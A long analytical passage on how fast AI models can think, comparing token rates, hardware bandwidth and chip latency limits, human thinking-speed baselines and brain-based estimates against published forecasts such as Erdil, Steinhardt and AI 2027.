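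When many chips share a model, reducing the bytes read per pass helps less than getting more tokens from each pass. In the earlier example, 26 H100s ran Llama 3 70B at 236 tokens per second and spent most of the time waiting for each other. With 4-bit weights, Erdil's formula gives a best speed of 412 tokens per second on ten chips, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Generating 3.4 tokens per pass spreads both the waiting and the reading over more tokens, so it would raise the speed from 412 to about 1,380 tokens per second if drafting took no time.

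However, a draft model with a billion weights needs about a millisecond per token on an H100, even with a megakernel. Drafting four tokens takes longer than the 2.4-millisecond pass that checks them, and the speed drops to about 540 tokens per second.

A small diffusion model can draft the whole block at once instead. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) studies this approach, in which the large model still checks every token and the output keeps the large model's distribution. The number of tokens produced per pass still depends on the acceptance rate, because a drafted token can be kept only if all those before it are accepted. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, each pass gives at most five tokens even if drafting takes no time, compared with about 20 for DiffusionGemma, which doesn't need a larger model to accept its tokens.

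## What it means for an AI to think faster than a human

A model that produces 50 or 750 tokens per second writes faster than a person, but whether it also thinks faster depends on what counts as a step of thought. Some estimates based on the switching speed of transistors give 10,000 times human speed or more, while others based on measurements of inner speech put today's models at about human speed.

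### The clock-speed argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a short version of the case for very fast AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain the reasoning on the book's website, in If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* It has three premises:

1. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second.
2. Transistors switch on and off billions of times a second.
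3. A machine needs at most 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike.

At a billion switches a second and 1,000 switches per spike, the machine produces a million spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

The neuron figure is rough, since some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, which would lower the answer to a few thousand. The figure of 1,000 switches is harder to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares count only the switches that have to happen one after another, not all the transistors needed to simulate a neuron, because the machine can use as many transistors in parallel as it needs. They imagine a pulse whose strength changes in 999 interactions along its path, each depending on the one before, and they consider that a generous allowance. The 1,000 switches don't include the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. They know of no agreed figure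 for that, but would be surprised if it took well over 1,000 switches in series. If it took another 1,000, the machine would still be 5,000 times faster than the neuron.

The argument also depends on the unlisted premise that the transistors never wait for data. The imagined machine wouldn't have to wait, because each neuron has its own transistors and hard-wired circuits determine which neurons fire next. A conventional computer has to fetch its weights from a separate memory. Yudkowsky and Soares's number is reasonable as an illustration of what physics allows, which is how they present it. But they also write that AIs could think 10,000 times faster "on current hardware", which isn't true of current computers, though it may be true of current transistors.

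### Bandwidth and the speed of light

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) considered whether data could arrive fast enough. The futurist Anders Sandberg had listed seven things that might stop an AI from rapidly improving itself, including bandwidth and the time light takes to cross a machine. Loosemore and Goertzel asked whether any of them would prevent AI from reaching 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, with much or all of the gain coming from speed.

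They thought bandwidth between separate AIs would matter only if the AIs ran out of other work while waiting for a free channel, which seemed unlikely for a research project with many parts. Bandwidth inside one AI worried them more. If every part of its working memory had to connect to every other part, doubling the number of parts would roughly quadruple the number of connections. But they expected that the AI's clock speed could rise by "several orders of magnitude" before bandwidth became a limit, because neurons are slow. A machine with the brain's design and pace would exchange signals about once a millisecond, and electronics can exchange them much faster.

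Electronics can exchange signals more often than neurons can. The best all-reduce among four GB200s takes 2.37 microseconds, so about 400 fit into a millisecond. However, Loosemore and Goertzel didn't consider how many bytes a conventional processor has to fetch for each step. The brain doesn't have to fetch the strength of a connection, because it is stored in the synapse that uses it. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, fetching limits one H100 to 24 tokens per second, about seven times as fast as people talk. Sharing the model among 26 H100s raises this to 236 tokens per second, about 66 times as fast as people talk, and adding more chips then makes it slower. On conventional hardware of that generation, bandwidth and delays become a problem before AI reaches 100 times human speed.

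Loosemore and Goertzel's answer on the speed of light has held up better. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the brain's chemistry limited it to the same speed at which light would limit an electronic version of the same design. Signal travel distances support their argument. A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of cable. A machine 1,000 times faster than their brain-like design would exchange signals every microsecond, long enough for a signal to travel 200 metres. At a million times the brain's pace, the signal could travel only 20 centimetres, or 10 if a reply had to come back. They made no claim about speeds like that, which they thought no one could yet analyse sensibly.

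### Why a clock tick is not a step of thought

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) objected to comparing neurons with processor clocks at all. A 1 GHz clock ticks once a nanosecond, but a GPU completes no useful part of a model's work in that time. On NVIDIA's A100, which runs at 1.41 GHz, reading from the L1 cache takes about 30 ticks and from the L2 cache 200 to 350. Because of kernel launch time and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip's arithmetic takes at least 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

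A language model has to do many of these in sequence. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications each, and left out attention on the assumption that it runs at the same time:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That gives 50 tokens per second for one stream, however many other requests the GPU processes at the same time.

Erdil then compared the hardware with the brain. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the same as an H100, on 20 watts instead of 700. One pass through a large model of the time took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and proposed comparing total arithmetic instead. Eight billion brains would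 perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. If the world's AIs performed many times more than that, Erdil would accept that they had come to think faster in an important sense.

The comparison with the brain is much less reliable than the timing of the multiplications. A chip's rating counts operations a user can tell it to perform, while the figure for the brain is an estimate of what neurons do internally. One reply to the post pointed out that a process requiring less computation might produce the same thoughts. Total arithmetic is also a poor measure of serial speed, because memory and delays limit a single stream long before arithmetic does.

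### Which of Erdil's numbers still hold

OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 15 times Erdil's limit of 50. That limit is based on 100 microseconds per multiplication, a figure that applies only to multiplications big enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A single stream doesn't need multiplications that big. With Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. Megakernels have since removed many of the pauses that contribute to that minimum, and speculative decoding can produce several tokens per pass.

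Erdil's number still describes ordinary service well. The large models of 2026 produce about 50 to 80 tokens per second at standard speed, although that partly reflects what providers choose to sell.

Erdil's 2025 study also shifted the explanation from slow multiplications to delays between chips. Without those delays, Erdil notes, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed by doubling the cost per token. Steinhardt (2023) had used the same rule in *What will GPT 2030 look like*. Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to work at five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. Cutting throughput fivefold would then make them another 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed. Steinhardt thought the rule would hold for speed-ups up to at least 100-fold. It fails once an extra chip adds more delay than it saves.

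At its fastest, GPT-5.6 Sol generates 750 tokens per second. Each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, which is over a million ticks of a 1 GHz clock. A person talking at a normal pace takes about 0.28 seconds per token, so the model is about 210 times faster. That is only about a fiftieth of the speedup you would expect from the clock-speed argument.

### The case for much faster machines

Several people who replied to Erdil agreed that clock speed is a poor measure but still expected AI to think far faster than people. One of them compared power density instead. A high-end processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, while the brain gives off about 0.01. If engineers could run the brain's computations on silicon, they could use 100,000 times as much power in the same space, usually by running the circuits faster. This shows that cooling and energy limit the brain more tightly than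 they limit a chip. But by Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of arithmetic, so much of the extra power wouldn't produce more thinking.

Specialised hardware is the more direct route. One reply proposed building a separate multiplier for every weight. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a test in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut that time to about 10 milliseconds. The improvements include shorter chains of reasoning, a huge vocabulary that lets the model write a program in a few tokens, fewer layers, higher clock speeds with better cooling, and chips with the weights built into the circuits.

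The 10-millisecond figure is a guess, and nobody has combined all of these changes. Several of them also make the model smaller. To compensate, Gwern suggests running ten small models side by side and picking the best answer, which helps only if something can recognise the best answer quickly.

Erdil's main defence was that a system can gain speed by giving up quality, so speed comparisons make sense only at equal quality. A program that picks tokens at random is extremely fast, and GPT-3.5 wrote faster than GPT-4, but Erdil considered GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. Erdil didn't deny that AIs could think faster than people, only that they think ten million times faster, a figure that comes from dividing 1 GHz by 100 Hz.

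Another reply claimed that whenever people have got AI to do a task, it has done the task far faster than humans, as computers did with arithmetic and later with writing text. Erdil answered that "far faster" covers very different speedups. A model writing 50 tokens per second was perhaps 20 times as fast as a quick typist, while a computer multiplies whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person.

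Erdil also suspected that the claim was true by definition, because people don't say that AI can do a task until it does the task well in a reasonable time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play chess as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary PCs were weaker, but Erdil argued that they could have matched the best humans given orders of magnitude more time per move, which would make them good but slow players. One critic doubted this because a PC of the time might have had 16 MB of memory, and extra time is of little use to a program that has run out of memory.

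Erdil did accept a weaker version of the claim. The computing needed for a given level of skill falls quickly, so a machine that is much slower than people at a task may soon be much faster, as happened in chess. A slow AI of human ability might therefore not stay slow for long, but the reason would be better software and cheaper computing, not the difference in speed between neurons and transistors.

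### How fast people think

A claim that an AI is ten times faster than a human needs a human baseline, and the candidates differ widely. Steinhardt collected several from psychology. People speak at about 160 words per minute, read at about 300, and can follow recorded speech at around 400. For silent thought, Steinhardt cites a 2016 paper by Korba, which found that people think in flashes of a few words, at about 380 words per minute, or about 4,200 if those flashes are expanded into full sentences.

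Steinhardt chose 380, mainly because most of the other figures are between 300 and 400. That is a weak reason, since reading and listening differ from thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, instead assumes that people think at about ten words per second. It projects that a leading company's research models will run at 230 to 430 tokens per second during 2027, which it describes as around 20 times human speed.

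*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures human speed in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A good typist writes 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister conclude that people act, perceive and think at around 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit, because rates are similar when people only have to memorise something. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder took about 5.5 seconds to absorb the arrangement, which is 65 bits of information, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising a shuffled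 pack of cards reached about 18 bits per second, and a champion at memorising strings of ones and zeros reached 5.

*Ultra Instinct* (2025) converts 10 bits per second into one token per second, for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. This conversion works only if all 1,024 tokens are equally likely, so that each carries 10 bits. In ordinary English, by Zheng and Meister's count, a token of three quarters of a word carries a little under 4 bits. Ten bits per second is therefore about 2.7 tokens per second, which matches the typist's 120 words per minute.

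The table compares these baselines with GPT-5.6 Sol at its standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second and its top speed of 750.

| Human baseline | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Model at 54 tokens/s | Model at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per second (*Ultra Instinct*) | 45 | 1 | 54 times faster | 750 times faster |
| Typing | 120 | 2.7 | 20 | 280 |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 15 | 210 |
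| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 8 | 110 |
| Thought, in flashes of words | 380 | 8.4 | 6 | 89 |
| Listening to fast speech | 400 | 8.9 | 6 | 84 |
| Thought (AI 2027) | 600 | 13.3 | 4 | 56 |
| Thought, in full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 0.6 | 8 |

The choice of baseline changes the answer by a factor of 93, much more than the 14-fold difference between the two services. Speech and typing are the easiest baselines to defend, because people and models both produce text and their speeds are easy to measure. Reading corresponds to prefill rather than decode, and the gap there is far larger, since 16 GPUs running Llama 3 405B can process about 5,000 input tokens per second. Reading speed does matter to someone waiting for an answer on a screen. Fifty tokens per second is about 2,250 words per minute, seven or eight times as fast as most people read, although Erdil described it as not far from human reading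 speed.

Bits can be applied to cubes and cards as well as text, but they measure how many possible actions a person chose between, not how hard the choice was. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves makes a choice worth about 5 bits. If the player thinks for ten minutes first, the rate is only 0.008 bits per second, even though the player was thinking the whole time.

### Whether a token is a unit of thought

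Tokens have a similar weakness, because many of a reasoning model's tokens are hidden from the user, and their number depends on the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six levels of reasoning effort, from none to max, and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. An answer that used the whole limit would take about 40 minutes at 54 tokens per second and just under three minutes at 750.

AI 2027 assumes eight hidden tokens for each visible one. On that assumption, a model running at 54 tokens per second shows the user six per second, or 270 words per minute, which is less than twice the speed of speech. At 750 tokens per second, the visible text appears about 23 times as fast as speech.

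People also think before they speak, so a fair comparison counts their thinking time as well as the model's silent reasoning. A consultant who spends three hours on a 1,000-word memo writes fewer than six words per minute overall, even if the typing takes eight minutes. A model that produces 270 visible words per minute is almost 50 times as fast, provided its memo is as good.

Steinhardt lists further reasons why words per minute is not a fair way to compare models with people. Models often write things that take people much longer than ordinary prose, such as code or arguments with references. But models also tend to be wordy, so each word conveys less. The number of tokens per word also varies between models and kinds of text. Steinhardt used four tokens for every three words but suspected that the true ratio was closer to three for two, or even two for one.

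A developer could also raise a model's real speed while lowering its token rate. With Gwern's huge vocabulary, a program that now takes 1,000 tokens might take 50. Even if each token took five times as long to generate, the model would finish in a quarter of the time, with a token rate 80% lower.

For these reasons, the token rate works well for comparing two machines that run the same model in the same way. It is unreliable for comparing different models, and even more so for comparing a model with a person.

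### Timing whole tasks

One reply to Erdil proposed a better measure, the time an AI and a human each take to solve a problem that both can solve. If one of them can't solve the problem, it is neither faster nor slower. By this measure, the reply put 2024 models at 10 to 100 times human speed. Erdil objected that a calculator would then count as a faster thinker than GPT-4. That isn't much of a problem as long as the kind of task is specified, and the natural choice is the hardest work that both can do.

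Failed attempts have to count too. If attempts are independent and someone has to check each one:

time per solved task = (time per attempt + time to check) / success rate

If a model takes four minutes per attempt, checking each attempt takes six, and half of the attempts succeed, a solved task takes 20 minutes on average. Running the model 14 times faster cuts this only to 12.6 minutes. A better model that ran at the original speed but always succeeded would cut it to 10 minutes. This illustrates Erdil's point about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

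*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports test results from Cerebras, which sells the hardware, on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed the tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard version, with no loss of quality. Its token rate is up to 14 times higher. If it was 14 times higher throughout the test, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went into work other than generating tokens, such as running tools. After the speed-up, this other work took up almost two thirds of the remaining time, so generating tokens even faster could have saved at most a little over a third of it.

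Cerebras also ran the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes in its fast mode, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes with comparable accuracy. Sol finished about seven times as fast, although Er gives an 11-fold difference in output speed. The models may have written different numbers of tokens or spent different amounts of time on other steps.

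Cerebras timed the models only against each other, so neither test directly compares them with people. The GDP-Val result can still be combined with a human time to estimate the difference. If an accountant needs four hours for a task that the standard model finishes in 20 minutes, the model is 12 times as fast as the accountant. The fast version would finish in about three and a half minutes, which is about 67 times as fast as the accountant. Its token rate alone would suggest 168 times.

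Physical work narrows the gap further. Another reply to Erdil described an AI that does ten years of engine design in a day. Each round of designs then takes a month to manufacture and a month to test. Ten rounds take about 20 months instead of a century, so the project is 60 times faster, even though the thinking is thousands of times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel expected such delays to shrink because clever researchers find quicker experiments. They noted that companies complain about the cost and shortage of scientists, not the slowness of nature. But companies may complain about scientists because scientists are the bottleneck today. If an AI removed that bottleneck, slow experiments would become the next one.

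## The data rates that ten-fold to million-fold speeds would need

To turn a claimed speed-up into a hardware requirement, an engineer needs a human baseline and a model to run. Five tokens per second is a reasonable baseline because it lies between the speeds of talking and reading. DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient model because its design is public. It has 671 billion weights in 61 layers and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so at 8 bits per weight it reads 37 GB per token. Leaving out the KV cache:

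bandwidth = speed-up × 5 tokens per second × 37 GB

time per layer = 1 second / (speed-up × 5 × 61)

| Speed-up | Tokens per second | Time per token | Bandwidth | Chips at 4 TB/s each | Time per layer | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 20 ms | 1.85 TB/s | 1 | 328 µs | 98 km |
| 100 | 500 | 2 ms | 18.5 TB/s | 5 | 33 µs | 9.8 km |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 µs | 185 TB/s | 47 | 3.3 µs | 980 m |
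| 10,000 | 50,000 | 20 µs | 1,850 TB/s | 463 | 328 ns | 98 m |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 2 µs | 18,500 TB/s | 4,625 | 33 ns | 9.8 m |
| 1,000,000 | 5 million | 200 ns | 185,000 TB/s | 46,250 | 3.3 ns | 1 m |

The 4 TB/s chip is the HBM3 processor that Davies and colleagues modelled in LIMINAL. The table counts only the chips needed for bandwidth. Storing all 671 GB takes at least seven of these chips, even at ten-fold speed.

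### Which limit comes first

The large models of 2026 run at 10 to 16 times the baseline at standard speed, and GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 150 times at its fastest. A single Rubin GPU has just enough bandwidth for a hundred-fold speed, although the model would need three of them to fit in memory.

At a thousand-fold speed-up, the obstacle is the delay between chips rather than memory bandwidth. Ten Rubin GPUs supply 185 TB/s, and a rack of 72 has enough bandwidth for a speed-up of about 7,500. But with three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, the delays over 61 layers add up to 61 × 3 × 1.5 = 275 microseconds per token, which exceeds the total budget of 200. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model would run at only about 730 times human speed. With the table's 47 chips, reading the weights takes another 197 microseconds, which reduces the speed-up to about 420.

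Shorter exchanges help a great deal. If each exchange takes 1 microsecond, waiting takes 183 microseconds and leaves 17 for reading, so the machine would need 544 chips instead of 47. At half a microsecond, it would need 85. In a review of LIMINAL, *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) similarly predicts that progress from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per second will require both faster memory and exchanges of under a microsecond. Beyond 20,000, or 4,000 times the baseline, it predicts that developers will need algorithms with fewer sequential steps.

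At a million-fold speed, arithmetic requires far fewer chips than bandwidth does. The model does about 74 billion operations per token, so 5 million tokens per second take 370,000 trillion operations per second. A chip like the one in the table can do about 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 165 chips would be enough for the arithmetic. Bandwidth requires 46,250 chips, about 280 times as many, and this ratio is the same at every speed.

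The same review objects that LIMINAL's reference chip has half the bandwidth of a real B200. Using whole B200s would halve the number of chips needed for bandwidth, but also the number needed for arithmetic, so the imbalance would remain.

The 46,250 chips would also have to be impossibly close together. With three exchanges per layer, each exchange has 1.1 nanoseconds, in which a signal travels about 22 centimetres through a cable. A processor die of this class measures about 8 square centimetres and is 0.8 millimetres thick. Even packed solid, with no memory, wiring or cooling, 46,250 of them would fill a cube 31 centimetres across.

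DRAM's latency also makes it too slow, whatever its bandwidth, because the experts a layer needs aren't known for certain until the previous layer finishes. With one 30-nanosecond DRAM access per layer, the waits alone would take 1.8 microseconds per token and limit the speed-up to around 110,000-fold. A dense model avoids this problem because it uses all of its weights for every token, so the machine can fetch them in advance.

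Finally, the arithmetic requires a minimum number of steps in sequence. DeepSeek-V3's vectors have 7,168 numbers. A circuit that adds up that many products in pairs needs 13 rounds of addition, and a layer has at least four matrix multiplications in sequence, so each layer needs about 50 rounds. To fit them into 3.3 nanoseconds, each round would have to take about 65 picoseconds, an eighth of a tick of a 2 GHz clock. Some circuits can do several additions in one tick, but there would be no time left for anything else.

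### How much the assumptions matter

The required bandwidth depends greatly on the baseline speed and the model. The next table shows the bandwidth needed for a thousand-fold speed-up with 8-bit weights. The baselines are the slowest and fastest from the previous section, the five tokens per second used here, and the 13.3 that AI 2027 assumes. The largest model, with 10 trillion weights, is the one AI 2027 forecasts for early 2027.

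| Model | Read per token | Human at 1 token/s | 5 tokens/s | 13.3 tokens/s | 93 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 GB | 5 TB/s | 25 TB/s | 67 TB/s | 465 TB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 GB | 37 TB/s | 185 TB/s | 492 TB/s | 3,440 TB/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 GB | 405 TB/s | 2,030 TB/s | 5,390 TB/s | 37,700 TB/s |
| AI 2027's model | 10,000 GB | 10,000 TB/s | 50,000 TB/s | 133,000 TB/s | 930,000 TB/s |

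The largest figure is 186,000 times the smallest, so the hardware needed to run "a thousand times faster than a human" depends heavily on the model and the baseline. If the human baseline is one token per second, DeepSeek-V3 would have one millisecond per token at a thousand times that speed. The exchanges would take 275 microseconds, and 13 of the 4 TB/s chips could read the weights in the remaining time.

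Model size also affects how fast a model can run on a given type of hardware. For H100s with a delay of 1 microsecond per hop, Erdil lists maximum speeds of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B (about 190 times the baseline), 148 for GPT-3 (about 30 times), 86 for PaLM-540B (about 17 times) and 56 for GPT-4 (about 11 times). The GPT-4 figure is based on an outside estimate of the model's design.

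Applying the same formula to DeepSeek-V3's active weights gives 470 tokens per second on 13 H100s, a 94-fold speed-up. In this formula, if memory bandwidth and hop delays both improve by some factor, speed rises by the same factor. A thousand-fold speed-up would need memory 10.6 times faster and hop delays 10.6 times shorter. A million-fold speed-up would need both to improve 10,600 times. Each hop would then last 0.09 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 3 centimetres.

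The other simplifications matter less. A text of 128,000 tokens adds 9.2 GB of KV cache, which increases the data per token by a quarter. Sankaralingam counts 61 billion active weights for DeepSeek-V3 rather than 37 billion, which would raise every bandwidth in the first table by 65%.

Getting several tokens from each pass helps more. At 3.4 tokens per pass, a thousand-fold speed-up allows 680 microseconds per pass. Exchanges take 275 microseconds, leaving 405 for reading data. If drafting took almost no time, a bandwidth of 183 TB/s would be enough, even with checking the drafted tokens doubling the data read. DiffusionGemma, a much smaller model, already runs at 290 times the baseline on a single H100.

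### Estimates based on the brain

These numbers all assume that language models will keep working as they do now. Another approach is to estimate how much data a computer would have to move to do what the brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects estimates for this purpose. The report is mainly about arithmetic, but Carlsmith warns that a computer matching the brain would also need enough memory and bandwidth.

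The simplest way to estimate the required data rate is to multiply the number of synapses by how often each receives a spike. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second. If a computer stores each synapse's strength in one byte and fetches it whenever a spike arrives, it needs 10 to 1,000 TB/s of bandwidth to run at human speed.

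A cruder simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would raise the requirement to between 100,000 and 1,000,000 TB/s. Storage is also a problem. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have taken up 10,000 TB. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing and fetching it.

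Carlsmith's "communication method" instead counts the messages that neurons send each other. The numbers come from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020) gives his reasoning. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can arrive at any of 1,000 moments, so it carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Timing a thousand times more precise would only double this to 20 bits.

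About 100 million axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, connect the two halves of the brain. Christiano used this number and estimates of the total length of the brain's wiring to calculate rates of about 1 GB/s for communication across the brain and 100 GB/s between neurons and their neighbours. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, is roughly ten times his figure for neighbouring neurons, and its bandwidth to other chips is roughly 300 times his figure for communication across the brain. Carlsmith had not vetted these estimates and gave them little weight.

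Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), started from how much information the brain stores. Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 GB. Memorising 100 bits per second for 25 years gives a similar total. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, has a bandwidth of 1 TB/s and could read 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes thought this was very likely enough for human-speed thought, especially since people don't search their whole memory for every idea. For example, someone may fail to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing.

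This argument implies that the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses also calculate, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex, for example, probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, while a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like computing, objected that such heavy compression would require much more arithmetic. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seemed to need fewer operations per thought than the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument implies. But his comparison counts one pass through GPT-3 as 0.3 seconds of human thought, and he offers it only as a rough guess.

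In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after considering people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Reading 100 GB a hundred times a second would take 10 TB/s, about half the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU.

| What the computer moves | Human speed | Thousand-fold speed | Rubin GPUs for thousand-fold bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages across the brain | 1 GB/s | 1 TB/s | 1 |
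| Messages between nearby neurons | 100 GB/s | 100 TB/s | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3's active weights | 185 GB/s | 185 TB/s | 10 |
| 10 GB of knowledge, 100 times a second | 1 TB/s | 1,000 TB/s | 52 |
| One byte per spike through a synapse | 10–1,000 TB/s | 10,000–1,000,000 TB/s | 520–52,000 |
| One byte per synapse every millisecond | 100,000–1,000,000 TB/s | 100 million–1 billion TB/s | 5–52 million |

The estimates differ by up to a factor of a billion because Christiano counted messages between neurons, while the synapse methods count the stored strengths that act on those messages. A conventional computer has to fetch those strengths, and one neuron's spike reaches about 1,000 synapses or more, so the computer moves far more data than the brain does.

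The required data rate also depends heavily on how much the brain's memory can be compressed. At one byte per synapse, that memory is at least 100 TB, or 10,000 times Byrnes's original estimate. Reading every synapse's data each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, multiplies the data rate by a further 1,000 to 10,000.

The synapse figures are therefore a good guide to the bandwidth a conventional computer would need to simulate a brain, but a poor one to how much intelligence requires. Byrnes compares such a simulation to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Language models already do many kinds of intellectual work with much less data movement. The message estimates, by contrast, are too low for a conventional computer unless it can keep its weights beside its arithmetic circuits.

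Running many copies doesn't narrow this range for a single fast mind. A comment in the discussion of *Brain Efficiency* estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network, using about a kilowatt per copy. With 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, the GPUs could together read the network's 100 TB of synapses ten times a second and use each read for all 1,000 copies. As with batching, switching off 999 of the copies would not make the remaining one think faster.

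### Published forecasts on the same scale

The next table converts published forecasts, which use different human baselines, to multiples of five tokens per second.

| Forecast | Tokens per second | Multiple of 5 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median for 2030 | 42 | 8 |
| Steinhardt, at a fifth of the throughput | 1,040 | 210 |
| AI 2027, average during 2027 | 230–430 | 46–86 |
| AI 2027, fastest option | 1,350 | 270 |
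| Sankaralingam, established technology | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Sankaralingam, new algorithms and hardware | 50,000–100,000 | 10,000–20,000 |
| Gwern, all improvements combined | equivalent to 225,000 | 45,000 |

Gwern's entry of 225,000 tokens per second comes from dividing the tokens the task originally involved, at most 2,250, by the guessed time of 10 milliseconds. The hardware wouldn't have to reach that rate, because part of the speedup would come from writing fewer tokens.

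In April 2023, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens per minute in Steinhardt's tests, or about eight per second, which matched his human baseline. The large models of 2026 are six to ten times as fast, which already exceeds his median forecast of a five-fold speed.

Steinhardt also calculated how fast a group of GPUs can work without leaving its arithmetic units idle. If a GPU has arithmetic speed C and memory bandwidth M, the smallest matrix multiplication that keeps it busy has sides proportional to C / M. The work grows with the cube of the side, so the time is proportional to (C / M)³ / C, and therefore:

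highest efficient speed ∝ M³ / C²

A GPU with faster arithmetic but the same memory is therefore less efficient at producing fast answers. From the A100 to the H100, the drop is about three-fold when 16-bit speeds are used for both, and the B200 recovers all of it. Steinhardt's figures show a twelve-fold drop, but they compare the A100's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.

AI 2027 calculated its speeds from memory bandwidth. It imagined a leading company with thousands of specialised chips, each with 720 TB/s of bandwidth and 17.8 TB of memory. A model with 10 trillion 4-bit weights takes up 5 TB. In the slowest arrangement, each chip serves 440 copies of the model. It reads 16 TB of weights and KV caches to generate one token for each copy, so each copy runs at 45 tokens per second. In the fastest, ten chips with a combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB/s share one set of weights and serve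 only ten copies. They read 5.3 TB to do the same, so each copy runs at about 1,350 tokens per second.

The fast figure assumes that communication between the ten chips takes no time. If each of the imagined model's 250 layers needed three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds, communication would add 1.1 milliseconds per token to the 0.7 milliseconds of reading, and the speed would fall to about 540 tokens per second. The forecast's summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, but its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is 32 times human speed by the forecast's own baseline.

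### What a faster mind would cost

The economist Robin Hanson considered how speed affects the cost of emulations, hypothetical copies of human minds running on computers. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the reasoning behind an estimate for his book about them. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. As long as computing is the main cost, a given amount of thought therefore costs about the same at any speed.

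Slowing an emulation down saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson estimated that the slowest emulations would run at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At the middle estimate, an emulation running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

On conventional hardware, running a language model faster reduces its total output more than Hanson's rule suggests. AI 2027's fastest option produces tokens 30 times faster than its slowest, but the same 1,000 chips produce about 15 times fewer tokens in total. Under Hanson's rule the total wouldn't change, and under Steinhardt's, in which cutting throughput by a factor of k raises speed by k², it would fall by a factor of only 5.5. The 15-fold drop would be larger if AI 2027's calculation included the delays between chips.

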